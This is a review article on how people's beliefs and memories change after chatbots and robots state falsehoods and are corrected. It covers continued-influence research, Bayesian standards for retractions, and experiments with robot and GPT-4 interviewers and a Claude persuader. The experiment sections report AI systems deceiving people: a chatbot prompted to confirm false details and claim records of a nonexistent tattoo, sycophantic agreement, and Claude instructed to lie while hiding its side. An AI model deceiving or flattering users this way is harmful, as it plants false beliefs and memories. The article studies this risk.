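# How people's beliefs change when chatbots and robots say false things and are then corrected

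## False statements, corrections and how belief change is measured

Conversational agents are chatbots and robots that exchange messages or speech with people. They sometimes say false things, either by mistake or because whoever runs them instructed them to. A correction is any later message, from the agent or anyone else, saying that the earlier statement was false. Psychologists studied how corrections affect belief for decades, mostly using written news stories, before anyone tried the experiment with a chatbot. The newer research uses the same designs and has some of the same problems.

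In the experiment in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a social chatbot made small talk with participants, turned the conversation to food and health, and made a false statement. One such statement was the common belief that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Participants rated their belief on a seven-point scale. After more small talk, the chatbot told one group that it had been wrong, which is called a self-correction. A user in that group might rate the spinach claim 6 before the correction and 3 after it. Those two ratings aren't enough to tell whether the correction worked, because her rating before she met the chatbot could have been 2 or 5, and she may also have stopped believing anything else it tells her.

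### Four outcomes

Studies of corrections measure at least four things, and often use one as a proxy for another. Belief in a claim, such as that spinach is rich in iron, is how likely the person thinks it is to be true. Memory of the event is what she reports having seen or heard, which matters most when the falsehood concerns something she witnessed. Trust in the agent is how willing she is to rely on its other statements. Later behaviour is what she does afterwards, such as what she buys or whom she votes for.

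The four need not change together, and even two measures of belief can disagree, so a study that uses only one can miss part of the result. In *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation*, Madsen, Desai and Pilditch (2019) gave 101 people short news reports in which a source made a claim that the same source or another one then retracted. They reported that people who had read the claim and its retraction still endorsed inferences that depended on the claim more than a control group did. But when asked directly how probable the claim was, these people rated it less probable than the control group did.

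Researchers also need to measure behaviour separately from beliefs. In *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024) showed Americans mock social media posts about invented politicians. One post accused a candidate of misconduct and the next refuted the accusation. In the first of two experiments, participants rated candidates whose accusations had been refuted about half a standard deviation lower than candidates nobody had accused (d = −0.56). When participants later chose between pairs of candidates, the gap remained but was about half as large (d = −0.26).

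### The misinformation effect

The older of the two main findings is that the wording of a question can change what people report remembering. In 1974 the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and her student John Palmer showed people films of car accidents. They asked some how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and others how fast they were going when they "hit" each other. People who heard "smashed" gave higher estimates. In a second study, they were also more likely to report, a week later, that they had seen broken glass, though the film showed none.

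*The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) traces the research that followed. In hundreds of studies, researchers showed people an event, introduced a false detail afterwards and then asked what they had seen. People remembered a stop sign as a yield sign, or a green jacket as brown. This is called the misinformation effect, in which false details encountered after an event enter a person's memory of it. The effect is larger when more time has passed since the event and when the false detail is repeated. A 2014 meta-analysis cited in the paper found that warning people after they had encountered the false detail cut the effect by nearly half on average, though results in single studies ranged from no benefit to complete removal.

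### The continued influence effect

In the misinformation effect, people mistake a suggestion for something they saw. The continued influence effect does not require this confusion. People keep relying on a statement after learning that it was false, even though they can often report that it was false.

*Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard task. Participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message attributes the fire to negligently stored flammable materials, and a later one retracts this. When asked why the fire spread so quickly, many participants still mention the flammable materials.

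In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) ran a series of experiments on why readers keep relying on false information after it is corrected. Readers who got the correction immediately drew as many inferences from the false information as readers who got it later in the account, even though they had less time to build on it. The false information continued to influence readers when it explained what had happened, but not when the text mentioned it only in passing. Giving readers another plausible cause reduced the effect more than a plain denial did.

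*A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that misinformation still has a small average effect after it is corrected (r = −.05, p = .045). For two groups of equal size, that correlation amounts to about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the p-value is just below the usual threshold of .05. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the falsehood, which is directly relevant to chatbots that correct themselves. They worked less well when the original source was credible, when people had met the falsehood several times, and when time had passed before the correction. The finding about delay does not fit well with Johnson and Seifert's, though their delay lasted only a few messages within one story.

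Some experiments detect no remaining effect of a false statement after it is retracted. Mickelberg and colleagues ran three experiments, each with about 300 people, who formed an impression of a man called John from 27 statements about his behaviour. One statement was damaging, and for some participants a later message retracted it. In the first experiment, the damaging statement was that John had an affair with his best friend's wife; in the second, that he kicked his dog in the head; and in the third, that he cut down his neighbours' chestnut tree. Without a retraction, each statement made people like him less. After a retraction, only the statement about the dog still had a detectable effect, reducing John's likability by about a fifth as much as it did when it was not retracted. The retractions in the other two experiments may not have been completely effective, because tests of whether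 any remaining effect was negligible were inconclusive.

### Why a falsehood outlives its correction

Psychologists have two main explanations. According to the first, people build a running account of an event, and a retraction leaves a gap in it. A reader who learns that flammable materials did not feed the fire no longer has a cause for it. A complete but wrong account can feel better than a correct one with a gap, so the reader keeps using the falsehood. Johnson and Seifert's results fit this explanation well, since a replacement cause fills the gap and retracting a falsehood that explained nothing doesn't leave one. Mickelberg and colleagues' results fit it less well. They included a supporting detail in every experiment (John and his wife had met with a marriage therapist, for instance) so that the retraction would leave something unexplained, but people still discarded the falsehood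 two times out of three.

The second explanation is that people store both the falsehood and its correction in memory, but recall only the falsehood when asked about the fire. That would account for the harm done by repetition. *Memory and belief updating following complete and partial reminders of fake news* (Kemp, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) provides some support. Across three experiments with real and fake headlines, people remembered the facts and judged accuracy better when they could recollect both the fake headline and its correction.

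Forgetting the correction probably contributes to the continued influence of false statements, but it cannot be the whole cause. The effect generally persists among people who remember the correction, contrary to a simple version of the memory account. When Cohen and colleagues repeated their analysis using only candidates for whom a participant had correctly identified every post, including the refutation, the lower ratings remained, both immediately and two days later. The results for participants' choices were less clear, partly because only 49 people in the second experiment had enough usable trials. In *To be continued*, a preprint reporting six experiments with 1,446 participants, people often relied on information they recognised as misleading, citing its relevance and explanatory value.

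### What a correction ought to do

None of this says how far belief should fall, and without that figure "continued influence" has no clear size. A small calculation supplies one.

Suppose a user thinks a health claim is as likely true as false. Her baseline belief, meaning her belief before the agent has said anything about it, is 50%. An assistant that she considers right 80% of the time then asserts the claim. She should expect that assertion 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false, so by Bayes' rule her belief becomes

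(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The assertion multiplied her starting odds of 1:1 by four. The assistant then withdraws the statement, saying only that it had no grounds for it. This is a bare retraction. It removes the factor of four and adds no other evidence, so she should return to 50%. The correct final belief depends on the starting belief, so a user who began at 30% and rose to about 63% should return to 30%.

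If the assistant also gives evidence against the claim, her belief should fall further. If that evidence is as strong as the first assertion was in the claim's favour, the odds become 1:4, or 20%. Real corrections often blur the difference between withdrawing a claim and giving evidence against it. "I had no basis for saying that" only withdraws the claim, while "that is false, and here is the study" also includes evidence for the opposite.

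People fall short of the first standard even when the task is almost entirely arithmetic. In *Retractions*, Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (2025) asked 1,212 people, across several versions of an experiment, to judge whether a "truth ball" was yellow or blue, and paid them for accurate estimates. The two colours were equally likely. The truth ball was in a box with four "noise balls", two of each colour, and participants saw the colour of each ball drawn but not whether it was the truth ball or a noise ball. A yellow draw is weak evidence that the truth ball is yellow, enough to raise a 50% belief to 60%. Sometimes the experimenters then revealed that an earlier draw had been a noise ball. Such a retraction should cancel the earlier draw exactly as a new draw of the opposite colour would, but beliefs moved about 50% less after a retraction than after the equivalent new draw. If the same shortfall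 applied to the health claim, the user would stop at about 65%.

The task used balls in a box, so it involved no politics and no story that a retraction could leave a gap in. The researchers argue that a retraction is harder to reason from because it has no meaning on its own, and the person has to work out what the withdrawn evidence had contributed. Participants did better when the retraction concerned the latest draw, which required going back only one step.

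Outside the laboratory, a listener whose belief stays above its baseline after a retraction may be reasoning correctly. The calculation assumed that the retraction was certainly right. If the user thinks there is a 25% chance that the assistant was right the first time and retracted by mistake, her belief should be 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 80% = 57.5%. Madsen and colleagues formalized this argument with a model built from their participants' own estimates of how reliable each source was. In the model, belief stayed above its starting point after the retraction, and the sources lost credibility. *The rational continued influence of misinformation* makes the same case against treating the effect as a bias by definition. The objection doesn't apply to the ball experiment, because participants had no reason to doubt the retraction.

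### Three tests of a correction

There are three ways to judge a correction of the health claim, and they can give different results for the same person. For example, a user might still be 40% confident in the claim after the assistant withdraws it and supplies the contrary evidence, while people who received that evidence without hearing the claim are 20% confident.

| Test | Compare her 40% with | Difference | Apparent verdict |
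|---|---|---|---|
| Against the peak | her belief after the false statement, 80% | 40 points lower | The correction worked well |
| Against baseline belief | her belief before the statement, 50% | 10 points lower | Nothing is left of the falsehood |
| Against correction only | people who heard only the correction, 20% | 20 points higher | The falsehood still has a hold |

The test against the peak is the easiest to pass, since any movement in the right direction counts. Passing it shows that a correction is better than no correction. The test against baseline is stricter because belief has to return to where it was before the false statement. Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado (2025), in *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction*, ran this test on 200 Americans, who rated how likely it was that a politician had taken a bribe before an accusation, after it, and after a second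 prosecutor denied it. Belief rose by about eight points on a hundred-point scale, then fell to within three points of its starting level, a difference that was not significant. Because the initial rise was small, the correction had little to reverse.

Combining these two tests has caused confusion. In 2023 Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín published a meta-analysis of corrections to scientific misinformation and found an average effect close to zero (d = 0.11, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.26). Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this figure pooled two different comparisons. Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, confirm that they counted the fall from the peak as positive and what remained above baseline as negative, then averaged the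 two. Under that rule a correction that brings belief from 80% to 65%, with a baseline of 50%, scores zero, because it removed 15 points and left 15. They explain that only 28% of the experiments reported both comparisons, and that each type taken separately showed signs of unpublished results. Those are fair reasons for a combined index, but its near-zero average does not mean that corrections do nothing. In the same data, the test against the peak gives d = 0.39.

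The baseline test is also flawed, because a correction can change belief independently of the falsehood. Contrary evidence lowers belief, so a person can finish below her baseline and still believe the claim much more than she would have if she had seen only the evidence. A correction can also raise belief. Someone who reads only that "John did NOT have an affair with his best friend's wife" may begin to wonder whether he did. A comparison with people who read nothing about an affair would make her suspicion look like the lingering effect of a false accusation, though she never saw one.

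Measuring how much of a falsehood's effect remains after a correction requires a control group that hears the correction but not the falsehood. If people are randomly assigned, the two groups differ only in whether they heard the falsehood, so a gap between their beliefs is the falsehood's remaining effect. Kemp and colleagues list this control among the established ones in the field, yet many experiments omit it. For example, the unaccused candidates in Cohen and colleagues' study had no refutation either, and the control group in Mickelberg and colleagues' study read a retraction of a harmless statement.

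A bare retraction is the exception, because it allows no sensible correction-only group. "I take back what I said about spinach" means nothing to a person who heard nothing about spinach. Since the retraction carries no evidence of its own, people who never heard the claim can serve as the comparison group instead. Gonçalves and colleagues made the equivalent comparison, using beliefs formed without the retracted draw, and beliefs after the retraction did not match those either.

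## Robots and chatbots that plant false details in witnesses' memories

Someone who has witnessed a robbery usually can't check what she saw. If an interviewer asks about the robber's tattoo and the robber had none, she has only her memory to rely on. Research on the misinformation effect has shown since the 1970s that people often remember false details suggested to them in this way. In most of that research, the false detail came from a person, a written text or a picture. Since 2013, a few teams have used robots and chatbots instead. The earliest robot had no detectable effect on what witnesses remembered, but witnesses who talked to a chatbot in 2024 reported more than three times as many false details as witnesses who had talked to nobody.

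### A robot interviewer

Bethel, Eakin and colleagues (2013), in *Eyewitnesses Are Misled by Human but Not Robot Interviewers*, showed 101 people a slideshow of a theft. The slides showed a man pretending to fix a chair and stealing money and a calculator from a drawer, according to Mississippi State University's *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* (2013). Every participant played a trivia game with NAO, a small humanoid robot. Then either a person or the robot, controlled by a hidden operator, interviewed each participant about the theft. There were two groups for each kind of interviewer, and in only one of the two did the questions mention objects that had not been in the slides. After more trivia, everyone took a memory test on paper.

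False details from a human interviewer cut the accuracy of witnesses' recall by 40% compared with an interview that contained none (d = 0.83). False details from the robot made no detectable difference. The robot and the human interviewers used the same script, and Bethel's team had told the humans to behave as robotically as they could.

Bilge Mutlu, who directed a human-computer interaction laboratory at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, suggested that people pick up behavioural cues from other people because they understand how people work, and that they don't understand robots in this way. Bethel hoped to use robots to interview children, who are especially suggestible. The police in nearby Starkville also wanted a robot, and one officer said it would be hard to accuse a robot of bringing its own theories to an interview.

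The experiment was too small to support that plan, since each test of the false details compared only 48 people. The published statistic for the robot implies an effect of about d = 0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.5 to 0.7, so a robot that misled people moderately well could easily have produced this result. For the human interviewer, the interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.4. The interval for the difference between the two effects just includes zero, so the experiment doesn't establish that the robot was safer, even though only the human interviewer's effect was statistically significant.

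*Reducing social demands in child eyewitness memory using robot interviewers* (Buchanan, 2017) offers some further support. It describes a study in which misleading information impaired children's memory when a person presented it but not when a robot did. Both interviewers were supposed to follow a protocol designed to get accurate testimony from children. Buchanan coded their behavior and found that the human asked more questions, gave more affirmation and nonverbal encouragement, and brought more prior knowledge into the interview, which the protocol forbids. The person may have been more misleading because she was more approving. If so, a machine that can show approval, which the robots of that time could barely do, should mislead people too.

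### A robot partner in a word test

In *Unavoidable Social Contagion of False Memory From Robots to Humans*, Huang, Cheng and Rajaram (2023) got nearly the opposite result. They adapted a method that psychologists call social contagion of memory. Originally, two people study the same household scenes and take turns recalling objects from them. One of them works for the experimenters and names some objects that were never there. The other person later tends to report those objects too. Huang and colleagues used a social robot in place of the person working for the experimenters.

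In two experiments with 120 people in all, a robot occasionally gave participants wrong information before a test of which words they recognised. Of the words it misinformed them about, 77% became false memories. The researchers concluded that the robot influenced participants as strongly as other people do. The words were emotionally neutral, so the robot did not have to say anything striking to have this effect.

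The 77% is hard to interpret without a baseline. In any recognition test, people claim to recognise some words that nobody has suggested to them, so the robot's effect is only the amount above that rate. The 77% also can't be compared directly with Bethel's 40%, which is a drop in overall accuracy.

Several things could explain why the robot in the word test misled people and Bethel's NAO apparently didn't. Bethel's slides told a story, so a witness who remembers the theft may notice that an extra object doesn't fit, whereas people trying to remember isolated words have no story to check them against. The NAO also put its false details in questions, where an inattentive listener could miss them, while the other robot gave people information about the very words they would be tested on. Since that information was only occasionally wrong, participants who were unsure of a word had good reason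 to rely on it.

The two studies were also ten years apart, and by 2023 people were much more used to machines that talk. This fits Mutlu's explanation, though Bethel's participants had some experience of the NAO because they had just played trivia with it. Nobody appears to have varied these factors within one experiment. The margin of error in 2013 was wide, so the simplest explanation may be that the NAO did mislead people somewhat but the experiment was too small to detect it.

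### A chatbot that confirms wrong answers

When Bethel's results came out, Selma Sabanovic, a roboticist at Indiana University, asked how someone would design a robot to draw out whatever information they wanted. Eleven years later, a team at the MIT Media Lab, working with Elizabeth Loftus, built something close to that. For *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues recruited 200 people online and showed them two and a half minutes of silent security footage of an armed robbery at a shop. The participants then played Pac-Man for a couple of minutes before the team randomly assigned them to four groups of 50.

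The control group went on to the memory test without an interview. The survey group filled in a form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. A third group answered the same questions from a chatbot that followed a script and did not comment on their answers. The fourth group talked to a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, and responded to what they said. Both chatbot groups believed they were talking to a police chatbot.

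One of the five misleading questions asked whether there was a security camera in front of the store where the robbers had dropped off the car, although the robbers had arrived on foot. When a participant said yes, the GPT-4 chatbot told her she was correct, added that the camera had probably captured the vehicle, and praised her attention to detail. Another participant correctly doubted that any of the robbers had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match its records and that only a small percentage of people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported having seen it. The chatbot was following the team's prompt, which told it to assess each answer, describe answers as consistent or inconsistent with the evidence, and stress how important the details were.

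After another short break, everyone answered 25 questions about the video on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). Any answer above 4 to one of the five critical questions counted as a false memory. A week later, 194 of the 200 took the same test again.

| Group | False memories at once | After one week | Above control at once | Above control after one week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
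| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% | – | – |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% | 10.8 points | 8.8 points |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% | 16.0 points | 8.0 points |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% | 25.6 points | 16.4 points |

The percentages are shares of the five critical answers. Chan and colleagues sometimes wrongly describe the 36.4% as a share of users. People in the generative group accepted an average of 1.82 of the five false details, compared with 0.54 in the control group.

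Putting the questions in a chat window made little difference, since results from the survey and the scripted chatbot did not differ significantly (p = 0.59). The generative chatbot added comments, so comparing it with the scripted chatbot tests their effect. The evidence for that effect is weaker than the headline result suggests. The reported p-value is 0.0395 after an adjustment for comparing every pair of groups. Elsewhere in the paper, the team describes a stricter adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, under which the difference would not be significant.

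It is not surprising that feedback matters, since earlier experiments had found that interviewers who confirm a witness's false answers strengthen the false memory. "When you give people feedback about their answers, you're going to affect them," Loftus said in The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*. A scripted chatbot with stock approving replies might have had as large an effect, but the experiment had no group that tested this. The experiment is therefore better evidence about false confirmation than about language models themselves, although a language model can tailor the confirmation to each answer at almost no cost.

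Chan and colleagues partly blame sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. Sycophancy could explain the chatbot's reply to the participant who said yes when asked about the security camera, but not why it told the participant who correctly doubted the tattoo that his answer contradicted the records.

That exchange also makes it unclear whether the test measured memory. If a person believes she is talking to the police and is told that police records mention a tattoo, she has evidence that there was one. She could reasonably answer 5 out of 7 without remembering a tattoo. The test question asks whether she saw it, which helps, but participants could not report that a detail came from the chatbot rather than the video. For this reason, psychologists who study false memory often ask about the source of each detail. The 36.4% probably includes both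 real memory errors and deference, in unknown proportions.

After a week, the rate of false memories had hardly changed in the generative group but had nearly doubled in the control group, which never used the chatbot. Chan and colleagues suggest that false memories from chatbots may be more stable than others. Measured against the control group, though, the chatbot's effect shrank by more than a third, from 25.6 percentage points to 16.4. One likely reason for the control group's rise is that the researchers had asked everyone in the test whether they had seen a robber with a tattoo, so by the second week this group had met the false details too. This is compatible with the team's suggestion that people confuse the sources of their memories as time passes.

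The confidence scores are weaker evidence than they look, because a group's average rises when more of its members have a false memory, even if nobody in it feels surer. The team scored confidence in a false memory from 0 to 3. Any answer that counted as a false memory scored at least 1, so averages below 1 are possible only if people with no false memories were counted as zeros. Immediately after the interview, the generative group averaged 1.02, about twice the control group's 0.475. The two other interviews also raised the score, and the differences among the three were not significant. After a week, the generative group averaged 1.12, above both the control group (0.68) and the scripted chatbot group (0.79). Confidence in true memories was about the same in all four groups both times.

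GPT-4 is several generations old, and as of December 2026 nobody seems to have published a replication with a current model. The result might not carry over, since a newer model could refuse to play a misleading police interviewer or could play one more convincingly. LC (2026) ran the nearest follow-up, which compares ways of helping witnesses remember. Participants watched a short robbery video and then wrote statements with help from either an ordinary GPT model or one that followed a standard eyewitness protocol.

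Chatbot interviews can improve witnesses' memories without distorting them if the questions are sound. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025), a chatbot asked mock witnesses a brief set of systematic questions before a person interviewed them in depth. The witnesses remembered more in the later interview, probably because the early questions gave them practice at recalling the event.

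### False details in a discussion of an article

The chatbot in the robbery experiment questioned people about something they had watched. Much of the same team then tested a more everyday case, in which people discuss an article with a chatbot after reading it. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) gave 180 people one of three articles, on elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK. After a short filler task, a fifth of the participants went straight to the test. The others either read a summary of the article or discussed it with a chatbot. Both the summary and the chatbot had an honest version and a misleading version that mixed false points with true ones. The model was the August 2024 release of GPT-4o.

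The memory test had 15 questions, each about whether a particular point had appeared in the article. Ten of the points were real and five were false. People could answer yes, no or unsure, and they rated their confidence each time. Those who had talked to the misleading chatbot reported the most false points and the fewest true ones.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues write in their abstract that the misleading summary increased false memories, but Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that the increase was small and not statistically significant. Both statements can be true if the averages rose slightly. With 36 people in each condition, only a fairly large effect would have been statistically significant.

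The team tested an honest chatbot as well as a misleading one, so they could separate the effect of the falsehoods from the effect of having a conversation. The robbery experiment had no honest chatbot group. The comparison between chatbot and summary is less clean, because a discussion may repeat the same false point several times while a summary states it once, and repetition strengthens the misinformation effect. Conversation isn't necessary to plant false memories. The MIT Media Lab reports that in another of its experiments, AI-edited images, and especially videos generated from them, raised false recollections by up to two times.

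In this experiment, talking to the misleading chatbot lowered people's confidence in their true memories, whereas the robbery chatbot had no effect on it. Perhaps the participants noticed that the article and the chatbot disagreed and became unsure of both. The robbery chatbot claimed to have records and praised people for agreeing with it, which would give them less reason for doubt. People who end up unsure are easier to correct than people who are confidently wrong, so it matters which outcome is more typical.

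Participants took the test right after the discussion, so the experiment doesn't show how long the errors last. They also had no stake in the articles and no other source to consult. The task also differs quite a bit from remembering a witnessed event. Someone who misremembers whether an article mentioned a point about Thai elections may have mixed up two texts on the same subject that she read within minutes of each other.

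### Whether distrust protects people

There is little sign that distrusting a machine protects witnesses from the false details it gives them. *Do not fear your robot overlords*, a New Zealand thesis, reports two experiments in which people watched a video of a crime and then read a witness statement that contained misleading information. The statement supposedly came from a robot, pictured as human-looking, mechanical or a blend of the two. Robots that look almost human tend to make people uneasy, so they were expected to mislead people less. The robot's appearance made no difference, even when the experimenter drew attention to how much people trusted it. Because the source was always a robot, the experiments can't show whether a person would have misled people more.

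In the robbery experiment by Chan and colleagues, how trustworthy participants rated the AI did not predict how many false memories they formed. People formed more false memories if they had less experience with chatbots, more experience with AI in general, or more interest in crime. The two findings about experience seem to conflict, and they came from an analysis with 17 coefficients, so they are best treated as tentative. The team had predicted that age, gender and education would matter, but none of them did.

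*Social perceptions of misinformation sources and memory* (Shao, 2026) reports three preregistered studies, none involving AI, in which people learned a short narrative and then answered an interviewer's questions about it. Some questions stated a falsehood, some only implied one, and a neutral set contained none. Participants then rated the interviewer's competence, sociability and morality. They gave lower ratings to interviewers who stated falsehoods, so to some degree they noticed a problem, but they did not mark down interviewers who only implied them. Both kinds of falsehood led to memory errors, and the ratings were not associated with how accurate people's memories were.

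The misinformation effect suggests why these studies found no correlation with trust. A person who mistakes a suggested detail for something she saw no longer connects it with whoever suggested it, so distrusting the source gives her no reason to doubt the detail. Beliefs about claims may work differently, since the credibility of the original source did matter in Walter and Tukachinsky's meta-analysis of corrections. Still, the lack of correlation in a few studies is weak evidence that trust never matters, and none of these studies varied trust strongly, for example by telling people that the agent often lies.

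Patients may also have to choose between what a care robot tells them and their own memory. Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, showed 176 people a video of a woman using a Furhat, a robot head with an animated face. At 4 PM the robot tells her it is time for her medication, but she remembers the time as 5 PM. Asked to put themselves in her place, 113 participants chose the robot's time, 53 chose the remembered time, one would not have taken the medication, and nine gave another answer.

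In some versions of the video, the robot explained itself when the user questioned it and showed its records, which revealed that someone had changed the schedule through a shared family account. Half of those who saw the robot that didn't explain itself thought the user was most likely at fault, usually because she had misremembered, compared with 22% of those who saw the robot that did. The share who blamed a change by somebody else was 5% without the explanation and 35% with it. But the explanation had no significant effect on what people decided to do. Of those who picked one of the two times, 73% followed the robot without the explanation and 63% followed it with the explanation.

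Wang and colleagues call this a tendency towards overtrust, and they point out that people often followed the robot even when they suspected a malfunction or interference. The word "overtrust" fits those people best. For participants who suspected no fault, trusting a stored schedule over someone's recollection is often sensible. Participants also weren't relying on their own memories, because the video told them what the user remembered. They were making a decision about a fictional patient, and a real patient who had taken her pills at five for years might be harder to persuade.

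### Warnings and corrections

Of the experiments with robots and chatbots described here, only Huang and colleagues' tested a warning, and none tested a correction. The others measured the effects of false details that nobody challenged.

Huang and colleagues used forewarnings, which come before the false information or along with it. Their robot told people that it had reservations about what it was going to say. Giving this warning once did not reduce the number of false memories. When the robot attached warnings to particular items, people became more cautious overall, but the items with warnings still turned into false memories. In a recognition test, being more cautious usually means saying yes less readily to every word, including words the person really saw, which isn't the same as telling true from false. The team still recommends frequent warnings as a fallback for agents that can't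 avoid uncertain information, though their results only weakly support this.

Older research on warnings is more encouraging. In the studies that Loftus and colleagues review, warnings given before the false information often helped people resist it, though the benefit faded after long delays. Among warnings given afterwards, those that named the specific false item worked much better than general ones. The results most likely differ because an experimenter who says that a particular detail was wrong gives people a reason to reject it, while a robot that voices a reservation says only that it may be wrong. People who think the robot is usually right may sensibly go along with it anyway. Many chatbots carry a standing notice that they can make mistakes, which is more like the robot's single warning than the warnings that have worked.

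Stronger safeguards did better in an experiment with a written report. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated police report on it, and some received a version with errors. The errors impaired people's memory of the incident and changed how they saw it, especially if they identified strongly with the police. The researchers tried asking readers to look for errors as they read and showing them the officer's body-camera footage. They describe both remedies as largely effective, but in a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), they call the protection partial. Both remedies make readers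 check the report against their own memory or a recording, and a witness to a street robbery rarely has a recording.

Chan and colleagues propose explicit warnings as a next step, and a retraction would be as easy to add to their design. Before the second test, the chatbot could tell half of the people it had interviewed that none of the robbers had a tattoo. Some people in the control group would have to hear the same denial, to measure the effect of the denial alone.

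## Language models and paid humans as persuaders for wrong answers

The chatbot in the robbery experiment slipped false details into its questions. A chatbot can also argue openly for a false claim, giving reasons and answering objections. To measure how well this works, researchers need questions with known answers. To compare chatbots fairly with people, they also need human persuaders who have a reason to try.

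### A quiz with paid persuaders

Liu, Salvi and colleagues recruited 1,242 Americans online for *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025). Of these, 888 took a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each. 180 of the quiz takers worked alone, 354 exchanged messages with a human persuader, and 354 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in 2024.

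The software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer on each question, so nearly every quiz taker with a partner encountered both truthful and deceptive persuasion. Quiz takers knew only that the partner might be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful". They had two to three minutes per question, and the rules forbade web searches.

Some questions were trivia statements to mark true or false, such as "Darwin's scientific voyage was on a ship called the Beagle." Others offered a choice between the right answer and an invented one, such as whether the capital of Vanuatu is Port Vila or Port Alba. The rest were forecasts, such as whether Tesla's share price would be higher in two weeks. Persuaders saw the correct answer to the first two kinds of question. For forecasts, which had no correct answer yet, they saw the recent trend.

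Everyone received £5 for about half an hour. The 50 most persuasive of the 354 human persuaders got another £10, and so did the 75 most accurate quiz takers. The persuaders' bonus averaged about £1.40 per person. The human persuaders wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. The experiment therefore compares Claude with amateurs who were only lightly motivated.

Claude's instructions described the quiz as a role-playing game that the partner had consented to. Claude could lie, but it was never to reveal which side it was on, and it was to write in a casual style with occasional typos. When its task was to talk someone out of the correct answer, the Beagle, Claude wrote that Darwin had sailed on the Endeavour and that it remembered this from a history of science class. A human persuader with the same task claimed to have read Darwin's letters and said that the ship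 was the Terrier, named after the builder's favourite breed of dog.

### Results for right and wrong answers

| Partner | Argued for | Chose the answer argued for | Answered correctly | Change from working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70.2% | – |
| Claude | Right answer | 88.6% | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| Human | Right answer | 85.1% | 78.0% | +7.8 points |
| Claude | Wrong answer | 45.7% | 55.1% | −15.1 points |
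| Human | Wrong answer | 35.4% | 62.4% | −7.8 points |

Claude was more persuasive than the humans when arguing for both right and wrong answers, and its lead was larger for wrong ones. People working alone already chose the wrong answer 30% of the time, so the 45.7% overstates how often Claude talked its partners into a falsehood, and the change in accuracy is a better measure. That change is larger when the forecasts, where nobody could strictly be lying, are left out. On the remaining questions, Claude's deceptive arguments lowered accuracy by about 19 points and the humans' by about 9.

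Claude's false arguments lowered accuracy by 15.1 points and its true ones raised it by 12.2, but people who get 70% right alone have much more room to fall than to rise. In net terms, the true arguments corrected about two-fifths of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong, and the false ones spoiled about a fifth of those that would have been right. When Liu and colleagues left out the 12 questions that more than 90% of people got right alone, the gain from true arguments rose to 15.3 points and the loss from false ones shrank to 10.9. This suggests a truth advantage, in which the same persuader convinces people more when arguing for true claims than for false ones. In this analysis, Claude's lead over the humans was significant for wrong answers but no longer for right ones.

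Across the whole quiz, Claude's good and bad advice nearly cancelled out. People who talked to Claude answered about 69% of questions correctly, no better than people did alone. But talking to Claude raised their average confidence in their answers to 78.9%, compared with 66.5% for people working alone.

Quiz takers became somewhat warier of Claude. Its lead over the human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question, almost entirely because its deceptive arguments became less persuasive. After a quiz taker had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, overall compliance with Claude was 60.5%, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Some of that gap could exist because people who resist an argument probably know more or trust less to begin with. But the same should have been true of people with human persuaders, whose compliance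 was 59.1% after resisting and 60.0% otherwise.

Ninety-one percent of those who gave an answer recognised Claude as an AI, so mistaking it for a person can't explain its success. About half of the people with human partners wrongly thought they were talking to an AI, but this made no significant difference to how often they complied.

In a follow-up study, 374 people took the quiz with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese language model, and 185 took it alone. Questions about personal finance and conspiracy theories replaced the forecasts. Accuracy was 75.3% for people working alone, 83.6% when DeepSeek argued for the right answer and 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one. The team recruited no new human persuaders, so they compared DeepSeek with those from the first study on the question types that both studies shared. DeepSeek was significantly more persuasive only when arguing for wrong answers (34.7%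 against 28.2%). This comparison is weaker than the one with Claude because participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

At the end, Liu and colleagues told participants the correct answers to all the questions except the forecasts. They did not ask about participants' beliefs again after this correction, so the experiment can't show how many people still believed what the persuader had told them.

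### Explanations, detail and confidence

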